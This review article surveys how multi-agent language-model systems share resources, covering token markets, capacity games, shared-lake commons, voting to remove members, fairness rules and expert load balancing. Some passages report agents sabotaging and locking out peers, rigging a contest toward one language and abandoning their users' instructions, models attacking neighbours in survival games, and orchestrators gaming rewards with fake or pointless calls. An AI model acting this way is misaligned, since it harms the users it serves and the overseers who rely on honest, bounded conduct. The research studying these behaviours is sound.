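| Largest family's share of the final group | 47% | 93% | 32% |

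Charging for tokens favored prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", which told the model not to show its working. This model needs to write out its working to get such problems right, so accuracy fell along with token use, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. At the start, an average agent lost 209 units per round and could last only about five rounds. By the end, it still lost 60 units per round. The market had mostly kept agents that lost money slowly, and few of their answers were correct.

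Accuracy also rose in the control group, but the increase was not statistically significant. The rewriting itself may have favoured longer, more careful prompts. If so, selection caused only part of the improvement under fines. Final accuracy under fines was still significantly higher than in the control group, at 94% compared with 67%. The rise in token use under fines was not clearly different from the control.

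The control also helps explain the loss of variety. Charging for tokens eliminated almost the same number of agents as random removal, but in eight of the ten token markets, the whole final group descended from one original agent, which never happened in the control. The loss of variety therefore came from which agents the market removed and copied, rather than how many. The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, so cost and quality may be less closely linked in other tasks. Still, a group that charges its members for tokens without checking their work could remove its most careful members first.

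### Release below a threshold

Some designs remove members by rating instead of by balance. Liu (2025), in *Free Agent in Agent-Based Mixture-of-Experts Generative AI Framework*, borrows the idea of free agency from baseball. Each agent gets a score:

score = α × accuracy + β × cooperation + γ × efficiency − δ × penalties

The weights depend on the application. If an agent's score stays below a threshold for a set period, the system releases it into a pool. A candidate from the pool then works on probation with limited access to data, and replaces the old agent if it does well enough. A released agent can return if it improves or if another part of the system needs its skills.

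Liu gives an illustrative example but no experimental evidence. In the example, a fraud detector's accuracy drops from 95% to 75%, and a replacement reaches 88% on probation and then passes 90%.

The length of the evaluation period affects how often a system removes good agents by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks, and the system removes it if it succeeds at fewer than 70% of the 20 tasks in an evaluation period. Chance alone gives it a 9% risk of removal at each review and a 60% risk over ten reviews. A longer period reduces this risk but delays the removal of agents that have become worse.

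### Bankruptcy and an orchestrator's choice

Removing agents when they go bankrupt uses less information than an orchestrator can use to decide which agents to drop. An agent's balance depends on its skill, luck, prices and competitors' strength, and doesn't show which of these caused a loss. An orchestrator can read the task and the agent's earlier reports, though it may have no reports from an agent it never calls. The two methods also differ in whether a dropped agent can come back.

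| Rule | What it uses | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy, Pilgrim and colleagues | Balance | None, and copies of more profitable agents take its place |
| Bankruptcy, Qi and colleagues | Balance after bids, rewards and rent | An amended version may enter |
| Threshold, Liu | Recent score | From the pool, after probation |
| Trained orchestrator | Task, reports and past rewards | Another call, if its probability hasn't fallen too low |

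Bankruptcy is especially hard on specialists. If searcher D's skills are needed for one task in twenty and rent is 1 credit per round, D has to make a profit of 20 credits on that task to survive. An orchestrator could leave D idle at no cost and call it when a suitable task arrived. Drexler and Miller proposed a retainer, a regular fee that other programs pay to keep a rarely used one available. They also saw that if several programs need the same specialist, each has a reason to let the others pay.

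## What agents do when nobody divides the resource

Orchestrators, schedulers and markets all limit what an agent can take by a rule. In groups without such a rule, each agent decides for itself how much to take from a common pool. An agent can end up with nothing even though nobody has rated it, because the others asked more often or had already emptied the pool.

### The capacity game

In the simplest version, N agents share a service that can handle C requests per round, and each agent decides independently whether to send one. If more than C agents send one, the service overloads and every request fails. Economists call this the El Farol problem, after a bar in Santa Fe that people enjoy only when it isn't crowded.

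When N agents share C units and can't talk to one another, each could request a unit with probability C/N, which makes average demand equal to capacity. With four agents and two units, each agent requests a unit with probability 1/2. Three or four agents request one in five of the 16 equally likely outcomes, so the service overloads in 31.25% of rounds.

Overload becomes more common if agents request more often, or if they tend to request in the same rounds. If each agent requests with probability p and any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is

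N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With four agents, a correlation of 0.25 therefore raises the variance by 75%.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had commercial language models play this game in groups of three or four, over 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew N and C and saw the demand in recent rounds, but couldn't communicate. With four agents and two units, smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded the service in 53.8% of rounds. Larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5%, more than twice as often as agents that decide by coin flip.

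The coin is a demanding comparison, given how the game kept score. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was room or for holding back when the service overloaded, and otherwise lost a point. Requesting therefore paid off if at most one of the other three agents requested, and holding back paid off only if all three did. If everyone requests with probability p, the two choices are equally good when

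(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

This gives p = 0.65 and an overload in 57% of rounds. Four agents that followed the prompt's instruction to maximise their own scores could therefore overload the service about as often as the smaller models did, so only the larger models' result needs another explanation.

Mori and Johnson also sorted the 154 agents from all the runs into three types with a clustering program.

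| Type | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Requests that succeeded | Average longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59% | 62% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20% | 10% | 74 rounds |
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85% | 13% | 35 rounds |

The paper calls these types tribes, but the agents never formed groups, since they didn't know who else was playing. The type labels are also confusing, because the "opportunistic" agents requested almost constantly and the "aggressive" ones were more moderate. Even though no allocator was withholding the resource, three conservative agents went 100 rounds without getting a unit.

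The agent types also cast doubt on the result for larger models. In the large-model experiments with four agents, 19 of the 20 agents were "aggressive", a type whose members requested during an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. But an overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so with an overload rate of 72.5%, the average agent must have requested during an overload in at least 54% of rounds. The 21% and 72.5% figures therefore can't describe the same runs. Mori and Johnson also acknowledge that the runs with large and small models may have differed in their prompts and in how much randomness the researchers added.

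The short personality description in each agent's prompt had a large effect on how often groups overloaded the service. The researchers tested groups of three larger models that shared the same description. With one unit available, cautious groups overloaded the service in 25% of rounds, contrarian groups in 70%, and optimistic groups in 89%. Agents choosing at random, with odds matched to that capacity, would overload it in 26%.

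### When more sophisticated agents help

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps. In the experiments, more sophisticated groups overloaded the resource more often when it could serve fewer than about half the agents, and less often when it could serve more.

Most of the experiments used seven agents, running on language models with only 124 to 410 million parameters. The models didn't reason about the game. Each received the recent demand as a list of digits and predicted the next one. Outside code converted this prediction into q, the chance that demand would stay within capacity, and combined it with the agent's disposition d:

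chance of requesting = d × q + (1 − d) × (1 − q)

An agent with d = 1 follows the forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite. In the more sophisticated groups, the agents used different models and adjusted d by trial and error. In the most sophisticated groups, they also joined tribes of agents with similar dispositions. The code contained the rules for forming tribes, so the experiment doesn't show that language models form them on their own.

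The simplest group, which did best under scarcity, consisted of coin-flippers whose coins were weighted to match the capacity, so "sophistication" here doesn't mean a more capable model. In the groups with tribes, about three or four of the seven agents made requests even when there was room for more. Agents that request about half the time will produce a reversal near one half, however intelligent they are. Seven agents flipping fair coins would overload a capacity of two units in 77% of rounds and a capacity of five in 6%. With coins weighted to match capacity, those rates would be 32% and 36%. The low overload rate under abundance also means that units go unused.

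With 15 agents, tribes lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there were six units and raised it by 8.9 points when there were ten. Johnson attributes the lower rate with six units to the fact that tribes of three can't all switch together the way a herd of seven can.

The paper counts holding back during an overload as a win. It reports that some agents won 84% of rounds when a single unit was available, but the system overloaded in 91.5% of those rounds, so these agents could have obtained the unit in at most 8.5%.

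Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested more directly whether a stronger model helps. In each round, eleven agents chose between two sides. Those on the less crowded side gained a point, and the others lost one. Some agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest used the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives average points per round.

| Agents using Pro | Pro | Flash-Lite |
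|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

Eleven coin-flippers would average −0.25, so Flash-Lite did about as well as chance on its own, and Pro did worse. A single Pro agent had an advantage that disappeared when more agents used Pro.

To explain this, Chong and colleagues suppose that weaker agents lean towards one side with probability ½ + ε, and that stronger agents choose the other side with probability q. A few strong agents will usually be in the minority. They start to crowd their own side when their share of the group passes

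f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

The estimates from the experiment, ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, put this threshold at 14%, close to the measured 13%. They are rough because each condition had only one to three runs. Also, six of eleven agents form a majority whenever they all choose the same side, so the Pro agents may have lost because they were alike rather than because they were more capable. Testing a group of six agents that use a weaker model would help separate the two explanations.

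Copies of the same model have trouble making different choices. *Crowded at the Frontier* cites an experiment from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) in which two players earned a reward for choosing differently. Copies of one model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Chong and colleagues tried giving every agent a private random number to break ties, but the agents rarely followed the number, and the stronger model's advantage didn't return.

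### A flooded queue and a contested codebase

Similar behaviour can overwhelm systems that look more like real workplaces. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents ran programs that asked for access 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. If agents face no penalty for a refused request, it makes sense for each of them to ask again immediately, but the repeated requests crowd out everyone's work.

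A scheduler can prevent many of the failures that occur when nobody divides the resource. *HiveMind* (2026) reports that in simulated coding sessions where at least ten agents shared one request limit, 72% to 100% of agents failed without coordination, compared with 0% to 18% with a scheduler.

Slowing down requests doesn't help when the agents' tasks are incompatible. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to a machine running a Python program. Each had instructions to rewrite the program in a different language, and none initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

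Agents of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into force (one agent locked the others out), passivity (all but one gave up) and truce (all agreed on a resolution). With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached an outcome within two hours.

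More capable agents weren't always less aggressive. Mythos agents often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards. In many of the successful truces, agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. Some Mythos 5 groups instead held a performance contest between the programming languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents abandoned their own users' instructions, so those users lost out even though the agents had settled the conflict peacefully.

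### Fishing from a shared lake

Overuse can destroy a resource that has to renew itself, whereas a queue is free again once the requests stop. GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, tested whether language models could avoid destroying such a resource. In its best-known setting, agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 units. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version without communication, reports that whatever remains after each round doubles, up to 100 units, and that the stock collapses if it falls below 5.

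If five agents each take 10 units from a stock of 100, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so the agents can harvest 600 units over 12 rounds. If each tries to take 12, the stock is down to 80 at the start of the second round and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents empty the lake. Their total harvest is 160 units. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in GovSim sustained the resource, and most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

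Newer models can still make this mistake. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 managed household electricity for 24 rounds. Each household could store energy, reduce its use, and draw on a shared reserve that renewed fastest when half full. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's withdrawals.

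All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew quickly enough to meet demand. In the scarcest condition, the households together needed 11 kWh per round, but the reserve could renew by at most 9.17 kWh. The reserve fell on average 39% to 58% below its best level. The households could have closed the gap if each had cut its night-time use by about 0.46 kWh, less than 5%.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion. The researchers calculated that self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before it. If they valued it at 90%, they would run the reserve down about as far as the language models did. The agents therefore behaved as if they gave too little weight to their own later needs.

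### Voting to remove a member

A group without an allocator can try to write its own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a GovSim lake and could propose laws as short Python programs. A law took effect if a majority approved it. Each agent needed 7 units per round and left the game permanently if its catch and savings fell short.

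When fish were plentiful, 75.0% of runs with lawmaking reached the end without starvation, compared with 52.5% of runs without it, although the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest condition, the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units, enough for four agents. Only 2.5% of groups with lawmaking avoided starvation, and none of the groups without it did.

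Agents often proposed removing members but rarely approved it. Across all conditions, they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named someone to be removed. In the harshest condition, 91 of 118 such proposals would have removed at least two agents, although the lake could still have fed four.

A shared reserve of 100 units raised the success rate in the harshest condition to 27.5%, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Extended reasoning produced the same success rate, but all 11 groups that succeeded with it removed someone.

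Rehm then showed agents versions of the same removal law. Agents voted for it 8.3% of the time when the preview named the agent that would go immediately, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would take effect only in a later crisis, so that the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them had noticed the clause.

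The text surrounding a law affected agents' votes as much as the law itself. Under severe scarcity, 91% of agents accepted their own removal after a note about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a note telling them to act in their own interest. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 points with a note requiring evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 with a note that the removed agent would die. Developers can learn more from these votes about the effect of a ballot's wording than about a model's settled views on removal.

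### Survival games

Agents in other simulations can remove one another without a vote. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures gathering food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still, and it gains 50 when it reaches a food source. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

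When food was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared without being told to. To test extreme scarcity, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's drop as evidence of a genuine survival instinct that weakens when the model thinks it is playing a game. But every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would occur by chance about one time in 12. The original prompt also told agents that they could "attack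 and kill" others for energy, so it introduced both the threat to their survival and a way to respond to it. The results show that some 2024 and 2025 models would attack when given that option, but this is not enough to establish a survival instinct.

### One persuasive agent

Other agents can also change how a model behaves. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on persuasive arguments for cooperation and placed it in a team with four copies without that training. The team debated and voted on whether to cooperate with another team or exploit it. Adding the trained model raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%.

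Much of the increase depended on the seed's arguments, because cooperation was only 38% when the seed could state its vote but not its reasons. A copy trained on general reasoning raised the rate to 41%, so part of the increase may have little to do with training in cooperation. The effect also varied with the scenario. In a separate test with teams of five, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% when the choice was between standard and priority access to graphics chips, but only from 32% to 36% in a trade dispute. A seed trained to argue for exploitation lowered cooperation among Llama agents from 62% to 13%.

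The researchers also tested the trained model in a Sugarscape world where agents trade in pairs. A population of 100 trained agents completed 91.5% of its trades, compared with 21.6% for a population of 100 untrained agents. In mixed populations, neutral agents completed 34.8% of trades with one another when there were no seeds, 34.5% when a fifth of the population were seeds, and 38.2% when half were. A few seeds therefore made little difference to agents that met only in pairs, although they can sway a group that hears every argument.

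### From games to working systems

The overload rates in these games depend on rewards and instructions that a working system may not share. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses an El Farol prompt that describes going to the bar as "usually the better choice", so heavy demand would partly reflect obedience to the prompt. Most working agents also cannot lose energy or kill a competitor, so attack rates from survival games are a poor guide to what they will do when a token budget runs low.

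The tendency of similar agents to make the same choice probably carries over better, because it also appears in ordinary work. Anthropic found that when 30 agents started building a game together, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents with different models, histories and instructions would presumably make the same choice less often.

Developers can change some of the conditions that lead to these failures. *DPBench* (2026) studied deadlock, in which each agent holds a resource that another is waiting for. The outcome depended on whether agents could exchange messages before committing themselves, what strategy the prompt gave them, and how many agents there were. Every model succeeded in favourable conditions. Remembering earlier rounds made no detectable difference when agents could not exchange several rounds of messages.

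Communication works less well in larger groups. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had to exchange requests and information to complete tasks, and they could help one another without giving anything up. Doubling the group from 10 to 20 agents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency from 99.8% to 73.2% and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%. Most models completed more tasks in total, but they struggled to keep up with requests from so many partners.

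## Fairness rules for orchestrators and what they cost

An orchestrator can stop agents from emptying a shared pool, but it can also leave some agents with nothing. Developers can limit this with a fairness rule, such as a floor (a minimum share for every member). These rules usually lower the group's output, at least by the orchestrator's estimates, so developers need to justify them.

### Why the shares of agents might matter

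On one view, fairness among interchangeable subagents is waste. If ten copies of one model search the web for one user, the user loses nothing when the orchestrator relies on three of them. The copies have no stake in being used, and guaranteeing a minimum share of tokens to a copy that adds nothing leaves fewer for the useful ones. The trained orchestrator that did well on programming tasks while rarely calling the manager roles supports this view.

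A group has more reason to keep its members when they differ from one another. For instance, a group that drops its trade-journal specialist does much worse on trade-journal questions. The purpose of a guaranteed minimum share for each member would be to protect the user, not the specialist. It limits the harm from underrating a member, but the resources it sets aside are wasted whenever the rating was right.

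Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that when agents act for different people, unfair shares for agents can become unfair shares for people. Personal assistants will compete for bookings, data and processor time on their users' behalf. More capable assistants tend to negotiate better deals, and small advantages can add up because assistants can negotiate far more often than people do. But giving agents equal shares would not give people equal shares, because some agents represent whole organisations and others represent nobody in particular.

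Tomašev and colleagues suggest an auction based on one devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources. The result passes Dworkin's envy test if no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own. If two assistants want the same holiday flat, one can give way for a payment and spend it on something its user cares about more. The researchers also note that a more capable agent can get more out of the same amount of currency, and that people without agents have no one to bid for them.

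*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) studies groups that repeatedly choose among options with uncertain payoffs. Its fairness rule gives each agent an equal say. In a group of N agents, each has at least a 1/N chance of getting its favourite option, and so can expect at least 1/N of the most it could have gained. An orchestrator serving four users would follow each user's first choice at least a quarter of the time.

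### Five rules

Let bᵢ be member i's share, uᵢ the value it produces, pᵢ its chance of being called, and N the number of members. The table lists five rules in this notation.

| Rule | Formula | What the orchestrator must know | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | bᵢ ≥ f for every member | Who the members are | Split one agent into several, or remove a member along with its floor |
| Max-min | Make the smallest bᵢ or uᵢ as large as possible | The shares, or how value grows with them | Understate the value a member produces |
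| Gini limit | G ≤ g | All the shares | Remove the worst-off member |
| Product | Maximise u₁ × u₂ × … × u_N | How value grows with each share | Claim that a member produces nothing until it has a large share |
| Guaranteed trials | pᵢ ≥ ε/N for every member | Who the members are and how often each is called | Use the trials for tasks that don't matter |

A floor is stricter than starvation freedom, which has no deadline. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026) defines starvation freedom as a guarantee that every permitted request eventually succeeds. Serving the N agents in rotation provides starvation freedom and also keeps their shares nearly equal. If every agent always has requests waiting, each agent's share after T decisions is within 1/T of 1/N.

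A Gini limit of 0.35 would allow shares of 3,000, 3,000 and 0 tokens, so it doesn't protect every member. An orchestrator can instead cap the largest share. *Computable Fairness* (2026) does this for a softmax allocator by reducing any probability above the cap to the cap and passing the excess to the agents below it. It repeats this step until no agent exceeds the cap. Suppose four agents have probabilities of 90%, 7%, 2% and 1%, and the cap is 50%. If the other three receive the excess in proportion to their existing probabilities, they end up with 35%, 10% and 5%.

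### What a floor costs

Tomašev and colleagues use the economists' term "price of fairness" for the value a group gives up to satisfy a fairness constraint. We can calculate it for the earlier example, in which three agents with v of 6, 3 and 1 each get a value of v·ln(1 + b) from b thousand tokens. With a budget of 6 thousand tokens and no fairness constraint, the weak agent gets nothing and the total value is 12.99.

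Guaranteeing the weak agent 1 leaves 5 for the other two. Their next tokens must be worth the same, so 6/(1 + b₁) = 3/(1 + b₂), which gives shares of 3.67 and 1.33. The total is then

6 ln 4.67 + 3 ln 2.33 + ln 2 = 9.243 + 2.542 + 0.693 = 12.48

which is 3.9% less than without the floor. The table applies the same calculation to other rules.

| Rule | Strong | Middle | Weak | Total value | Loss |
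|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.33 | 1.67 | 0 | 12.99 | – |
| Floor of 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 12.81 | 1.4% |
| Floor of 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 12.48 | 3.9% |
| Gini coefficient of at most 0.3 | 3.34 | 2.01 | 0.64 | 12.62 | 2.8% |
| No share above half the budget | 3.00 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 12.51 | 3.7% |
| Max-min share, or product of values | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10.99 | 15.4% |
| Max-min value | 0.34 | 0.80 | 4.86 | 5.30 | 59.2% |

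A floor of 0.5 causes little loss, but doubling it to 1 nearly triples the loss. The cap causes about the same loss as a floor of 1 but gives the weak agent only a quarter as much, since most of the tokens it frees go to the middle agent. Equalising the agents' output causes by far the largest loss, because the weak agent needs four-fifths of the budget to match the others.

These loss figures are right only if the orchestrator has rated the weak agent correctly. If the agent is useless, with a v of 0, the floor of 1 lowers the total by 9.3%. If it is as good as the strong agent, the floor raises the total by 23%. The floor breaks even when v is about 1.73. If v can only be 1 or 6, the chance that it is 6 must be at least 15% for the floor to raise the expected total. An orchestrator that judged this chance correctly would give the agent resources without a floor. The floor helps only if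 the orchestrator's estimate is too low, or if the group learns something from the agent's results.

Guaranteed trials reveal a searcher's success rate more directly. Suppose searcher B answers 60% of questions correctly, and the orchestrator must send 5% of questions to searcher D. In 1,000 questions, D gets 50. If D's true success rate is 40%, the group loses about 10 correct answers. If it is 80%, 50 trials are enough to make D's advantage clear, and switching to D then gains about 20 correct answers per 100 questions. The loss from trials is therefore small compared with the loss from overlooking a better searcher, provided that the group has many similar tasks ahead and can check the answers.

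Stricter rules can cost far more. *Strict Fairness at What Cost?* (2026) studies a principal that pays agents by contract to carry out tasks and must leave none of them envying another. With n agents, the principal's best revenue can be higher without this rule by a factor that grows at least as fast as n^(n−1). That is a worst case constructed for a proof, but it shows that the price of envy-freeness has no fixed upper limit.

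### Splitting one agent into several

Any rule that divides resources by counting agents rewards owners for having more of them. For example, if a server divides its capacity equally among N active agents, an owner with m agents gets m/N of it. Two owners with one agent apiece would each get half, but if one registered eight more agents, that owner would get 90%. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

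Fernandez proves that no rule that ignores ownership can guarantee owners equal shares when they have different numbers of agents, because such a rule treats nine agents with one owner the same as nine agents with nine owners. One remedy is to give each owner a quota that their agents share. Another is to weight each agent by 1/m, where m is the number of agents its owner has. Both require the allocator to know who owns each agent, and an owner who poses as several people can still get more than an equal share.

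Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring proof of personhood, a credential showing that a unique human being stands behind an account. Existing systems rely on people vouching for one another or on iris scans. Proof of personhood helps when each person is due an equal share, but it doesn't determine how much an organisation's agents should get.

### Training an orchestrator under a constraint

A developer can subtract a fixed penalty for unfairness from an orchestrator's reward, but it is hard to know in advance how large the penalty must be. Lagrangian methods adjust it during training. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *TAMAS*, use one in LAMaS, an orchestrator that learns to answer quickly without losing accuracy. If T is the time a question takes, C its cost, and S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the aim is to

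minimise the average of λ_t T + λ_c C, subject to average S ≥ S₀

Here S₀ is the accuracy floor, and λ_t and λ_c are fixed weights. LAMaS makes the floor part of the reward by giving accuracy an adjustable weight λ_S, the Lagrange multiplier:

R = λ_S × S/S₀ − λ_t T − λ_c C

After each batch of questions, with average accuracy S̄, it updates the multiplier:

λ_S ← max(0, λ_S + η(1 − S̄/S₀))

If the floor is 80% and a batch scores 60%, the bracket is 0.25. The multiplier then rises by a quarter of the learning rate η, and correct answers count for more in the next batch. When a batch scores above 80%, the multiplier falls and speed counts for more.

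On four tests, LAMaS took less than half as long as three other trained systems and was slightly more accurate. An earlier account, *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reports that accuracy stayed close to the floor during training while the time per question fell.

However, the floor is a target rather than a guarantee. On a programming test, raising it from 95% to 105% of the reference accuracy raised the measured accuracy from 94.7% to 96.2%, about two more problems out of 131, and increased the time per problem from 17.9 to 23.5 seconds. The reference accuracy was probably close to 96%, so the highest floor would have required more than 100% accuracy. The multiplier could also change little during training. It started at 1 with an η of 0.01, and the 33 training problems, used four times in batches of four, allowed only about 33 updates. Even if every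 batch had fallen 10% short of the floor, the multiplier would have risen only to about 1.03.

It is also unclear how much the floor contributed. Shi, Zheng and Lou tested a simple version that only penalised time, and its accuracy was 1.3 to 5.3 points lower than LAMaS's. But besides the floor, this version lacked LAMaS's method of attributing delays to the slowest chain of calls and its controller for stopping early. On competition mathematics, removing those two features one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 0.3 points, which together equal the full 1.3-point drop. On the test of professional knowledge, they account for only about 1.1 of the 5.3 points, so the floor may have mattered more there.

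A fairness floor could enter the reward in the same way. This is an inference from the method, since LAMaS has only an accuracy floor. Let sᵢ be member i's share of the calls in a run, s̄ᵢ its average over a batch, and f the minimum share. Each member then gets its own multiplier μᵢ:

R = S − λ_c C + Σᵢ μᵢ(sᵢ − f)

μᵢ ← max(0, μᵢ + η(f − s̄ᵢ))

If f is 5% and searcher D receives 1% of the calls, D's multiplier rises after every batch until calling D is worthwhile. The multiplier would also measure how much value the group loses because of the floor. For the three agents with a floor of 1, the weak agent's multiplier would settle at 0.79, because each further thousand tokens is worth 1.29 to the other agents and 0.50 to the weak one. A multiplier of zero would mean that the group loses nothing. But the orchestrator could collect the bonus by giving D pointless tasks, much like the fake parallelism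 in Kimi's training, so someone would have to check what the calls were for.

A developer can also optimise for fairness and make throughput the constraint. Lee and colleagues designed Duru to minimise the slowdown of the worst-off tasks while keeping throughput within a chosen tolerance of a fast baseline's.

### A fairness constraint in a simulated hospital

Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, have trained a team under an adjustable fairness constraint, though not one made up of language models. Three simple agents with different skills had to resuscitate a simulated patient by fetching equipment, compressing the chest and giving rescue breaths. The researchers measured how evenly they shared the work with Jain's index:

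J = (Σwᵢ)² / (n × Σwᵢ²)

Here wᵢ is the number of tasks agent i completed. The index J is 1 when all agents do equal work and 1/n when one agent does all of it. Training raises a multiplier when J is below a threshold and lowers it when J is above the threshold. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Success rate | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 83% | 0.33 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 30 | 90% | 0.47 |
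| Threshold of 0.55 | 93% | 0.60 |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Threshold of 0.85 | 86% | 0.93 |

With three agents, the lowest possible index is 0.33, so one agent did almost all the work in the team trained without a fairness term. Every team trained for fairness succeeded more often than that team. A moderate constraint may have helped by making the agents use their different skills. Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.85 lowered the success rate by 7 points, and the multiplier reached its maximum in every run, which suggests that the strictest threshold was hard to meet.

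Ekpo and colleagues report that the constraint held at least 99% of the time, but with a threshold of 0.75, the average index at the end of an episode was only 0.67. The two figures must measure different things, so the method appears to distribute work more evenly without reliably reaching the chosen threshold.

### How language models keep their own experts in use

A similar allocation problem arises inside many language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains that, without a balancing mechanism, routers usually send tokens to only a small subset of the experts. Only those experts learn, so the rest stay undertrained. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) calls this routing collapse.

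The standard remedy adds a balancing term to the quantity that training minimises. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its common form:

L = L_task + λ × n × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i received, and Pᵢ is its average probability under the router. With four experts and one expert per token, n × Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1 if the router uses them equally and 4 if it always picks the same one.

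Balancing has its own drawbacks. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) shows that a closely related term is smallest when every expert gets the same use, which works against specialisation. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two aims that the term combines, preventing collapse and spreading work evenly over the hardware. Only the first allows specialists to have unequal workloads. If λ is too large, the hardware aim interferes with learning the language.

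An alternative from the Chinese company DeepSeek does not change the training objective. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes how it steers tokens toward underused experts by giving each expert a bias, which is raised after each batch if the expert had too little work and lowered if it had too much. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared the two methods in models with 64 experts per layer. The vectors that the router uses to match tokens to experts were much more alike with the balancing term than with the bias. Forcing equal use through the objective can therefore make experts less distinct, which reduces the benefit of having several.

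An orchestrator could use the same device by adding a bonus to D's score until D reaches a minimum share. But the main reason for balancing experts is that an unused expert never trains and so stays weak. This doesn't apply to a frozen subagent, which is equally good however often it is called. Calling it more often only improves the orchestrator's knowledge of it.

### When a few trials aren't enough

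For members that do learn from their work, a small guaranteed share may not be enough. Sinha and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Dynamics of Collapse and Recovery in Clustered Federated Learning*, studied a system in which many devices, called clients, train several shared models without pooling their data. Each client normally trains only the model that best fits its data. If all the clients start by choosing the same model, it becomes a compromise between their different needs, and the other models never improve.

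Sinha and Chatterjee prove that this can last forever. In their example, two groups of clients share two models. No client ever picks the unused model if, for both groups, it is worse than the active model's starting point and worse than the eventual compromise. This is true even if the unused model could have become much better than the compromise for one of the groups.

Recovery takes exposure, persistence and selectivity, meaning that the neglected model must receive updates, keep receiving them, and get most of them from the group it suits. If e is the model's distance from what that group needs, each update changes it to

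(1 − η)e + ηc

where η is the learning rate and c is the pull from clients that the model doesn't suit. With an η of 0.1 and no such pull, one update leaves 90% of the distance and 20 updates leave 12%. If both groups send updates, c keeps pulling the model back toward the compromise.

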